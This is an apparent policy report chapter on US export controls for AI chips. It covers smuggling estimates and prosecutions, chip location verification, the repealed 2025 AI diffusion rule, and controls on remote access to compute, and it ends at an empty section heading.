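The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero explains China's restraint in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She says Chinese officials blame the new rule on divisions within the administration, so they want to preserve their relationship with Trump and negotiate an end to the spiral of controls. That would make their restraint conditional, and the short extensions let them reconsider in January.

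Timing favors China in such a dispute. A cutoff of rare earths could stop some factories within months, while a new chip control changes the compute ratio only as fast as China would otherwise have added chips. An American president might therefore give up a control before it had done much good, as happened with the Affiliates Rule. But Beijing can't use the threat freely, because a long cutoff would push the United States and its allies to build their own mines and refineries, just as the chip controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry.

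## Estimating and stopping chip smuggling

Nvidia reports its legal sales to China, but researchers have to estimate how much is smuggled. The best estimates suggest that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China about as much compute as it had bought legally since 2020, and perhaps considerably more.

### How restricted chips reach China

An AI chip may change hands several times before anyone switches it on. The designer sells to a server manufacturer, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that each of these sales is an opportunity for diversion, meaning that someone sends the chips to a country or customer the rules exclude. Often the buyer on paper is a shell company in a country outside the controls, according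 to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

The chip designer usually knows its own customer but not the customer's customers, and it has little commercial reason to ask, because it earns the same money wherever the chip ends up. Officials at BIS don't know much more, since they have to work from trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional visits to buyers. Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them fairly openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid it. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls rest on the assumption that somebody can check who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no means of checking.

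Public records reveal very little of the smuggling trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that searches such records for illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $15 million, less than 1 percent of the amount involved in one American criminal case.

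### Counting chips nobody declares

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total amount of chip smuggling twice, once from the chips that left the legal supply chain and once from the dealers who sell them in China. Since a smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate begins with cases from 2024 and 2025 alleged in indictments and journalism. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the compute.

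Epoch AI then lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, and takes about 20 percent off the whole list for inaccurate reporting. It then raises the total to account for undetected diversion, dividing it by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has become public.

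The midpoints of these ranges give a rough version of the calculation. Three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and the other 30,000 come to about 191,000. Taking off 20 percent leaves 153,000. The result now depends on the detection rate:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 50% | 310,000 H100e |
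| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's central guess is about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a note to the report gives 10 to 60). Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from its range, and gets a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33 percent. It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier sales. That is reasonable, but investigators may know of cases they haven't made public. For example, BIS held some of Supermicro's shipments long before prosecutors announced charges.

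For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI guesses that only 82 percent of chips go through dealers, which raises the total to about 146,000. The full simulation also covers 2025 and allows for a few very large dealers. Its median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

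Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is closer to the higher of the two original medians (700,000) than to the lower (530,000), even though the lower estimate has more weight, because both distributions have a long upper tail. A very high draw from either estimate raises the average more than a very low draw can reduce it.

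Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent. The estimates share some cases and newspaper investigations, so the interval should probably be wider. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the total is above 300,000. That seems slightly too confident, because its own discounts reduce the known cases to about half that number, and the rest comes from the detection rate.

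### Why the published estimates differ

Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk adopted that figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
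| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 H100e | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's chip count is only 23 percent higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figure, but its total in H100 equivalents is 47 percent higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newest, the B200 and B300, while ChinaTalk assumes more of the older H100s. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's assumption has some support, since the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most widely available model on the Chinese black market in mid-2025.

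The three estimates are much less independent than they look. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS method. Their rough agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. The estimates are also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median of 240,000 H100e by 30 percent after the Supermicro charges became public, and another large case could have a similar effect.

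### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder and other people who worked there with diverting these servers to China. They allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion worth to a company that had no room to store or use so many, and that most of them then went to China through brokers.

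The indictment is more specific about $510 million worth of servers, which it alleges reached China in April and May of 2025. Scaled by dollar value, that is about 29,000 H100e, compared with 141,000 for the full $2.5 billion. An indictment is an accusation, but prosecutors need enough evidence to persuade a grand jury, so Epoch AI reasonably gives this case more weight than one based only on journalism.

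The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. About 50,000 chips, or 37 percent, were unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't count. If none went to China, the rough estimate above would fall from 610,000 H100e to 430,000.

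The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of publishing an update on the Megaspeed case in mid-November. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) summarizes the update. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officers inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over and opened a criminal investigation. The update included no charges and no count of diverted chips. Megaspeed denies breaking any law and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

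On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, hours after Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not claim that any had occurred. No charges were public at the start of December.

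The listing came about two years after the investigation began and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Part of the delay may have been political. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in 2025, citing permission from a senior Commerce official, and that Commerce later paused its work. The department says it acted "strictly by the book," according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked Commerce whether Nvidia influenced the investigation. Commerce may instead have paused its work to avoid interfering with a criminal investigation, as agencies often do.

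### Small for America, large for China

Smuggling can seem trivial beside American spending. At the prices in the Supermicro case, 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips would cost about $12 billion over two years, while global investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The smuggled chips make up only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

But the lead depends on the ratio between the two sides' compute, and China's is small. Epoch AI calculates that smuggled chips were about a third of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. They are a smaller share of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e, which includes rented chips. Subtracting ChinaTalk's own smuggling estimate from that total leaves about 2.35 million. The table adds Epoch AI's low, middle and high smuggling estimates to that figure and uses the earlier formula, in which G is the yearly growth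 of China's effective compute.

| Compute smuggled by the end of 2025 | Share of China's total | Lead lost if G = 15 | Lead lost if G = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 11% | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 660,000 H100e | 22% | 1 month | 2 months |
| 1.6 million H100e | 41% | 2 months | 4 months |

Smuggling has therefore probably shortened the bloc's lead by a month or two, far more than the legal H200 deliveries of 2026 have. If the Chinese government could gather all the smuggled chips in one project, that project would have about as much compute as xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the end of 2025. But the chips are scattered among many buyers, some of whom ordered only 200 or 300 at a time. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well large clusters would run without Nvidia's help.

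Enforcement is unlikely to recover many of these chips. It could reduce future smuggling, but the gains would be modest. If smugglers would otherwise repeat their 2025 volume of 480,000 H100e, halving that volume would add about ten days to the lead for that year when G is 15, or about 16 days when G is 5. The gain would be smaller if buyers who couldn't get smuggled chips rented chips abroad instead.

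Enforcement can also work by making smuggling more expensive. Dealers in some of Epoch AI's cases charged 1.3 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Server prices in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that smugglers were not keeping up with demand, although the price rise alone doesn't show how much of the shortage was due to better enforcement.

### More investigators and better records

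Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. More staff would mostly help against large, repeated schemes, which leave evidence such as invoices, bank transfers and employees willing to talk. The extra staff would cost little compared with the trade they police. For example, 100 more investigators at $250,000 a year each would cost $25 million a year, or 1 percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

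The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). A whistleblower program makes sense because moving thousands of servers takes many people, and a report from any one of them could expose the smuggling.

Commerce noticed the Megaspeed problem early but was slow to act, so investigators alone wouldn't have solved it. They lacked a quick way to establish whether chips were missing. A registry of every chip's owner and intended location could let BIS compare a company's purchases with the chips it has on site. Every reseller would have to report its sales, and the registry would be of little use unless someone checked the entries.

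Random inspections can expose large diversions with only a few checks, but they are poor at finding small ones. Suppose inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 37 percent are gone, as the Megaspeed figures suggest, ten picks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent are gone, inspectors need about 300 picks for a 95 percent chance. Inspections also have to come at short notice, or the company can prepare for them.

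### Asking the chip where it is

A chip could also help prove its location. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because network traffic also causes delays.

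*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges that location verification requiring only new software is feasible and relatively cheap. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) is more cautious, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warning that serious weaknesses have received too little attention. Still, in its simulations of more than 10 million combinations of assumptions, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location pings did. The paper recommends using pings to find suspicious cases and inspectors to follow them up.

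Pings would be most useful for detecting when chips sold to, say, a data center in Malaysia stop responding from there. A chip that doesn't respond may be smuggled, broken or just disconnected, so somebody still has to investigate. Pings also wouldn't detect a Chinese company using chips in Malaysia over the internet, because those chips are where they should be.

The chip industry has opposed a requirement to track chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed methods "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the requirement, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that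 Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, says chips already report their temperature and power use.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that a location feature would give hackers a new way into the chips. This risk is serious because the same chips run important systems in the United States and allied countries. The objection is stronger against a remote off switch than against software that only responds to a ping, and independent testing could reduce the risk.

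More ambitious hardware would probably come too late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop a chip that securely records how much computation it has done, and another 4 years for such chips to become widespread.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. They expected a final text in December.

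The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips exported or transferred abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report signs of diversion. But as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead of pings, and the bill doesn't require the inspections to be unannounced. A weak mechanism could therefore satisfy the law while catching little smuggling.

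If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and Commerce used the whole year, the requirement would begin in December 2027, when the takeoff might already be under way. It would not affect chips already in China. It could matter more in a slower takeoff, because the world's stock of compute grows so fast that chips sold after 2027 would soon outnumber all earlier ones.

BIS has acted faster by changing who needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that since November 19 exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the final buyer is an American company. BIS cited the risk of diversion in these countries. The requirement lets officials question a buyer before the chips leave, which is much easier than finding the chips afterwards.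 It also burdens honest customers and adds work for an already overstretched agency, and smugglers may move their shell companies to countries that aren't on the list.

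## Licensing chip exports worldwide: the 2025 AI diffusion rule

The license requirement that BIS imposed on five more countries in November 2026 was a much narrower version of the AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued on January 13, 2025, a week before the end of the Biden administration. That rule would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close partners. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally removed most of it 22 months after it was issued.

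### Why license exports to everyone

If controls apply only to China, Chinese companies can still buy chips through resellers in other countries or rent them there remotely. The rule was also meant to keep other nondemocratic countries from importing enough chips to overtake the United States as a place to train AI. Egan notes that some of these countries have plenty of capital, readily available energy and few regulatory obstacles, while American developers struggle to get power and permits for new data centers. If one of them did overtake the United States, a takeoff could begin in a country that belongs to neither side, and its government might let Chinese developers share in it.

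The official notice, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), puts more emphasis on misuse, such as AI that helps people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, adds a commercial aim. It argues that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails."

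### Three groups of countries

The regulatory text, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), sorts countries into three groups:

- Close partners: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). Companies based in these places could import any number of chips without a license if they promised not to pass them on to anyone outside the group.
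- Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The presumption of denial continued to apply to them and to their companies' branches elsewhere.
- All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

The first group contained the countries whose cooperation the chip controls most depend on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But it left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, so the rule would have divided the EU's single market.

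For each country in the middle group, BIS would normally approve licenses until the chips licensed since the start of 2025 reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, and would then refuse any more through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap comes to 50,000 H100s, the figure the White House gave. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States could get its cap doubled.

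The cap was set in units of processing power, so a country could not have got around it by buying newer chips. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a country could have imported only about 20,000 B200s. The cap equaled a quarter of 1 percent of the compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The national cap would have had little effect on small buyers. Any company outside the embargoed countries could receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. These chips didn't count toward the cap, and according to the White House the overwhelming majority of orders fell within this limit. BIS counted a parent company's and its subsidiaries' purchases together, so a buyer couldn't increase its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

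Large data center operators could apply for approved status, which also put their chips outside the national cap. There were two kinds:

- A universal operator, based in the United States or a partner country, could build in any country outside the embargoed group. It could place at most 25 percent of its AI compute in the middle group and at most 7 percent in any one of those countries. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States.
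- A national operator could be based anywhere outside the embargoed group but needed separate approval for each country in which it built. Its limit in each country rose every quarter, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.

For example, an American cloud company with 2 million H100e could have placed up to 140,000 in the United Arab Emirates and 500,000 in the middle group as a whole, as long as at least a million stayed in the United States. It could have placed more chips abroad only if it also added more in the United States.

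The national cap thus applied mainly to buyers who wanted more than a small order but hadn't accepted the American security requirements. Under those requirements, operators had to meet the US government's cybersecurity standard for its most sensitive unclassified systems, vet anyone with unescorted access to the building, and keep the main servers in windowless rooms. They also had to report their chips to BIS twice a year and get rid of advanced Chinese AI chips and networking equipment. National operators had to list their customers as well and explain how they could verify that no chips had left the country. The rule gives the example of timing pings to nearby secure servers.

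### Planning a data center in Poland

Suppose a Polish company had wanted to build a data center with 200,000 H100s in 2026. The table shows what each route would have allowed.

| Route | H100s allowed in Poland | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 a year | Buyer promises to follow US end-use rules |
| Ordinary licenses | 50,000 through 2027, shared by all such buyers in Poland | BIS approves each order |
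| Ordinary licenses after a government agreement | 100,000 through 2027, also shared | Poland aligns its controls with those of the United States |
| Approval as a national operator | 120,000 in the first quarter of 2026, 170,000 in the second, 220,000 in the third | Security requirements and an arrangement between the two governments |
| An American universal operator with 3 million H100e builds it instead | 210,000 | Security requirements and the 7 percent limit |

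Buying the chips through small orders would have taken well over a century, and ordinary licenses would have covered too few chips even if no one else in Poland had wanted any. The rule would have let the company run a large data center itself only under American supervision, as an approved national operator. It could then have installed 120,000 chips at the start of the year and the rest in the third quarter. Otherwise, an American cloud company would have had to own the data center, with the company as its customer.

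The rule also restricted how an approved operator could use its data center. The operator could run finished models for customers without special limits, and could adapt an existing frontier model if this took no more than a quarter of the computation used in the original training. It needed permission from BIS to train a new frontier model in a middle-group country, or to train one anywhere for a customer based outside the partner group.

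The separate ban on training was necessary because the caps were too high to prevent it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that BIS set the national operators' limits one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. The rule controlled models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach that threshold in about two months. At the same rate, a cluster of 320,000 reaches it in nine days and performs about 10^27 operations in three months.

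The rule also set no limit on how many national operators BIS could approve in the same country. Three of them could together have had 960,000 H100s in Poland by 2027. The rule's strength would have depended less on the caps than on how many operators BIS approved and how well it supervised them.

### The first control on model weights

A company that steals or buys a finished model doesn't need the chips that trained it. The AI diffusion rule therefore contained the first US export control on model weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training. BIS would normally refuse a license to send the weights of a controlled model to a company based outside the United States and the partner countries. The control also covered models that foreign developers trained on chips subject to US rules.

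Companies from the partner group could store such weights in secure data centers in the middle group. To slow theft, operators had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for a thief to copy the whole model within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

The control did not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, or to closed models trained with less computation than was needed to match the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models, including Chinese ones, improved. The exemption makes sense, since there is little point in guarding a model when an equally good one is free, but it means the control would have protected only the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones. Customers in the middle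 group could still have used American models over the internet.

### Arguments over the rule

Supporters saw the rule as a bargain in which other countries got American chips in exchange for keeping them secure. Because data center operators badly wanted the chips, the rule could require inventories, customer lists and security standards that BIS could hardly have imposed otherwise. BIS also argued in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that publishing limits for three years would help industry plan. The rule would also have removed some paperwork, since the 2023 controls already required licenses for dozens of countries and made no exception for small orders.

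The AI diffusion rule at first appeared to have support in both parties. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), written by the law firm Clifford Chance soon after the change of government, noted this apparent support and the Biden administration's statement that it had consulted the incoming administration.

Foreign governments were much less happy. Egan reports that the European Commission called European purchases of AI chips "an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk." Poland's deputy prime minister called the rule "incomprehensible." Israel convened an emergency panel, and India signaled that it would object in Washington. Few of these countries would have needed more than 50,000 H100s soon, but Egan thinks the impression that Washington was limiting their sovereignty may have done as much damage as any shortage of chips.

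Chip and AI executives warned that the rule would hold back development. Oracle, which rents out computing power in many countries, suggested that it would help Chinese companies, saying a better name would be the "Export Control Framework for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC" (SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker). Oracle and Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, had an obvious commercial interest, but the objection deserves an answer because a country that hits a cap has a reason to look for another supplier.

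In 2025, China was in a poor position to be that supplier. Egan notes that it had not shown it could make competitive AI chips in large numbers, and that many of Huawei's best chips had reportedly come from TSMC. While Chinese developers are short of chips, every chip Huawei exports is one fewer for training Chinese models. The rule would have hurt Huawei by requiring approved operators to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because foreign customers would give Huawei revenue and a reason to improve its software.

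Egan considers the rule's goals sound but its methods too restrictive and unilateral. As evidence of the harm, she cites motions in the Dutch parliament for a national cloud and a European plan to raise the equivalent of $230 billion for AI data centers. But these also reflect broader disputes with Washington, and the Netherlands was in the group the rule favored. A European cloud may well run on Nvidia chips, so it wouldn't necessarily reduce demand for American hardware.

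A smaller favored group would be easier to supervise, but more countries would resent being left out. Admitting the whole EU would probably have removed much of the European anger without weakening the controls much, since EU members in the middle group could already buy models and cloud services from members in the favored group. The Gulf states were a harder case because they had the money and energy to host frontier AI, which the rule was meant to prevent.

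### Eighteen months of unenforced law

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement.

However, an agency can't repeal a regulation with a press release, and the rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The announcement was also unclear about the rule's status. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, the web version described Commerce as having "announced" a rescission, while the PDF version used the word "initiated".

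BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule raised doubts about an older and more important control, the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and companies asked BIS whether it still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

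Commerce drafted a replacement, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation," and sent it to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking. Its stated purpose was to rescind parts of the AI diffusion rule and provide a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology. BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to the blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

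GAO issued its decision on May 12, 2026, in response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has a set period to reject it through a fast procedure. Commerce argued that its press release was only the first step toward a repeal. GAO agreed that the repeal was not yet final, but found that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was a final decision that changed companies' rights and obligations. The order was therefore a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

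The decision did not make Commerce start enforcing the AI diffusion rule. Pillsbury, another law firm, said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. An exporter could reasonably expect not to be prosecuted for ignoring the rule, but the requirement remained in the regulations and a later official might decide to enforce it.

BIS finally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that imposed new controls on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The control on model weights and several of the license exceptions disappeared. Morrison Foerster identifies two provisions that survived:

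- An exception for manufacturing lets companies ship chips without a license to private firms that develop, produce or store them, as long as neither the firms nor the final customers are Chinese or from another embargoed country.
- The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing still covers chips going anywhere in the world, for example from a Taiwanese factory to Brazil.

The second provision gives BIS jurisdiction over the chips, but a shipment needs a license only if BIS requires one for its destination. The Trump administration thus gave up worldwide licensing but kept the jurisdiction that makes it possible.

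### Deals in place of caps

Commerce planned to negotiate with individual countries instead of sorting them into fixed groups, according to Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule*. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that a new policy might become part of tariff negotiations. Negotiating separately can account for differences that fixed groups miss, such as a higher risk of diversion in one country than in another. But it also lets the US trade access to chips for concessions unrelated to AI or security.

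The first big agreements came in the same month. The one with the United Arab Emirates included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi agreement consisted of more than $80 billion in deals between companies. In July 2025, Egan noted that the two sides were still working out the details, including security measures.

The Emirati figure reflects a large change in policy. If all the chips were H100s, one year's imports would be ten times what the AI diffusion rule allowed the country under ordinary licenses over three years. If they were B200s, they would equal 1.25 million H100e, or 25 times the cap. That would be almost half of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China can use, and about three-quarters of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

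Whether the new Abu Dhabi campus strengthens the bloc depends mainly on who owns and uses its chips. The AI diffusion rule would also have let an American universal operator build a very large data center there, but its size would have been limited in proportion to the operator's total compute. If American companies control most of the new campus, it adds to the compute they can use and gives them energy they might not get at home, but if an Emirati developer controls it, the UAE could become a serious competitor. While chips are scarce, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for American data centers, though this matters little if they have no electricity to run it.

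If Chinese companies used a full year's imports of B200s, China's compute would grow by 45 percent, and the bloc's lead would shrink by about seven weeks when G is 15. If they used a tenth of the imports, the lead would shrink by six days. Security measures that kept Chinese use to a small fraction would therefore make the deal much less dangerous to the bloc's lead over China than its size suggests.

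In July 2025 the administration made promoting exports a general policy. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes the White House's plan for winning the AI race and the three accompanying executive orders. One of them, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), established a program to export "full-stack" packages, which combine chips with the software and AI models that run on them, so that other countries would adopt American technology and standards before anyone else's.

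The Biden administration had also wanted the world to use American AI, and its rule tried to achieve this by making generous access conditional on security. The exports program instead tries to make American products easier to buy. This could help American companies win customers and earn revenue to pay for more chips. But more sales abroad don't by themselves keep frontier training inside the bloc, and a package with tens of thousands of chips needs the same protection against smuggling and unauthorized use as any other shipment.

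### Judging a rule that BIS never enforced

The four months between the rule's publication and its abandonment provide good evidence of the diplomatic harm it caused. Allies objected before BIS had denied anyone chips under the rule. The benefits would have come later and depended on years of supervision, so there is no evidence of them. BIS set up a public dashboard to track how much of its cap each country had used, but last updated it on the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

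The smuggling cases provide only a little evidence of whether the rule would have worked. Megaspeed, the company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, was based in Singapore, which was in the middle group of countries. To keep growing, it would probably have needed approval as a national operator, which required naming its customers and reporting its inventory. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, only weeks after companies would have had to start complying, so the rule would have come too late to stop most of those purchases. The $510 million worth of Supermicro servers allegedly reached China in April and May of that year.

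Even if the rule had halved smuggling, it would have added only days to the bloc's lead over China. Its larger potential benefit was preventing a new center of frontier AI from developing outside the bloc, which a formula comparing only the bloc with China can't measure.

Later events support the rule's reasoning more than its design. The administration that had rejected worldwide licensing later required licenses for five more countries, with an exemption for American buyers similar to the earlier rule's preference for American operators. But it kept the list short and set no national caps, which suggests it agreed the problem was real but still thought the original solution too broad.

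The prospect of a cap may also have made Gulf governments more willing to accept American conditions, since they negotiated while the rule was officially due to take effect. But they wanted the chips badly and had other reasons to please Washington.

If a takeoff began, BIS could bring back worldwide licensing quickly. It still has jurisdiction over foreign-made chips, and the November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published. Setting up supervision would take longer. The AI diffusion rule gave operators a year to meet its main security standards, and BIS would have had to find people to check compliance. A bloc that waited for clear signs of a takeoff could stop new shipments almost at once, but the chips already abroad would be in data centers that nobody had inspected.

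## Controlling rented computing in data centers abroad

Chinese companies use many of the advanced chips in data centers abroad through remote access, which means renting them over a network without importing them. ChinaTalk estimates that this gives China about a million H100 equivalents of computing power, more than legal chip purchases and smuggling combined. US law generally allowed remote access until November 2026.

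### Why renting a chip was not an export

US export controls apply to things that cross a border or change hands abroad, such as chips, machines, software and technical information. An engineer in Beijing who runs a program on a chip in Malaysia receives only the results. BIS therefore concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise let foreigners use a program on an American server as long as they couldn't download it.

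The export rules did depend on who owned the chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters have needed a license since November 2023 to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if its data center is in another country.

The guidance did not restrict renting. A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance needed a license to buy 10,000 H100s, but a Malaysian-owned company could buy them without one and rent them all to ByteDance. BIS also told genuine data center operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

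### The known deals and the estimate

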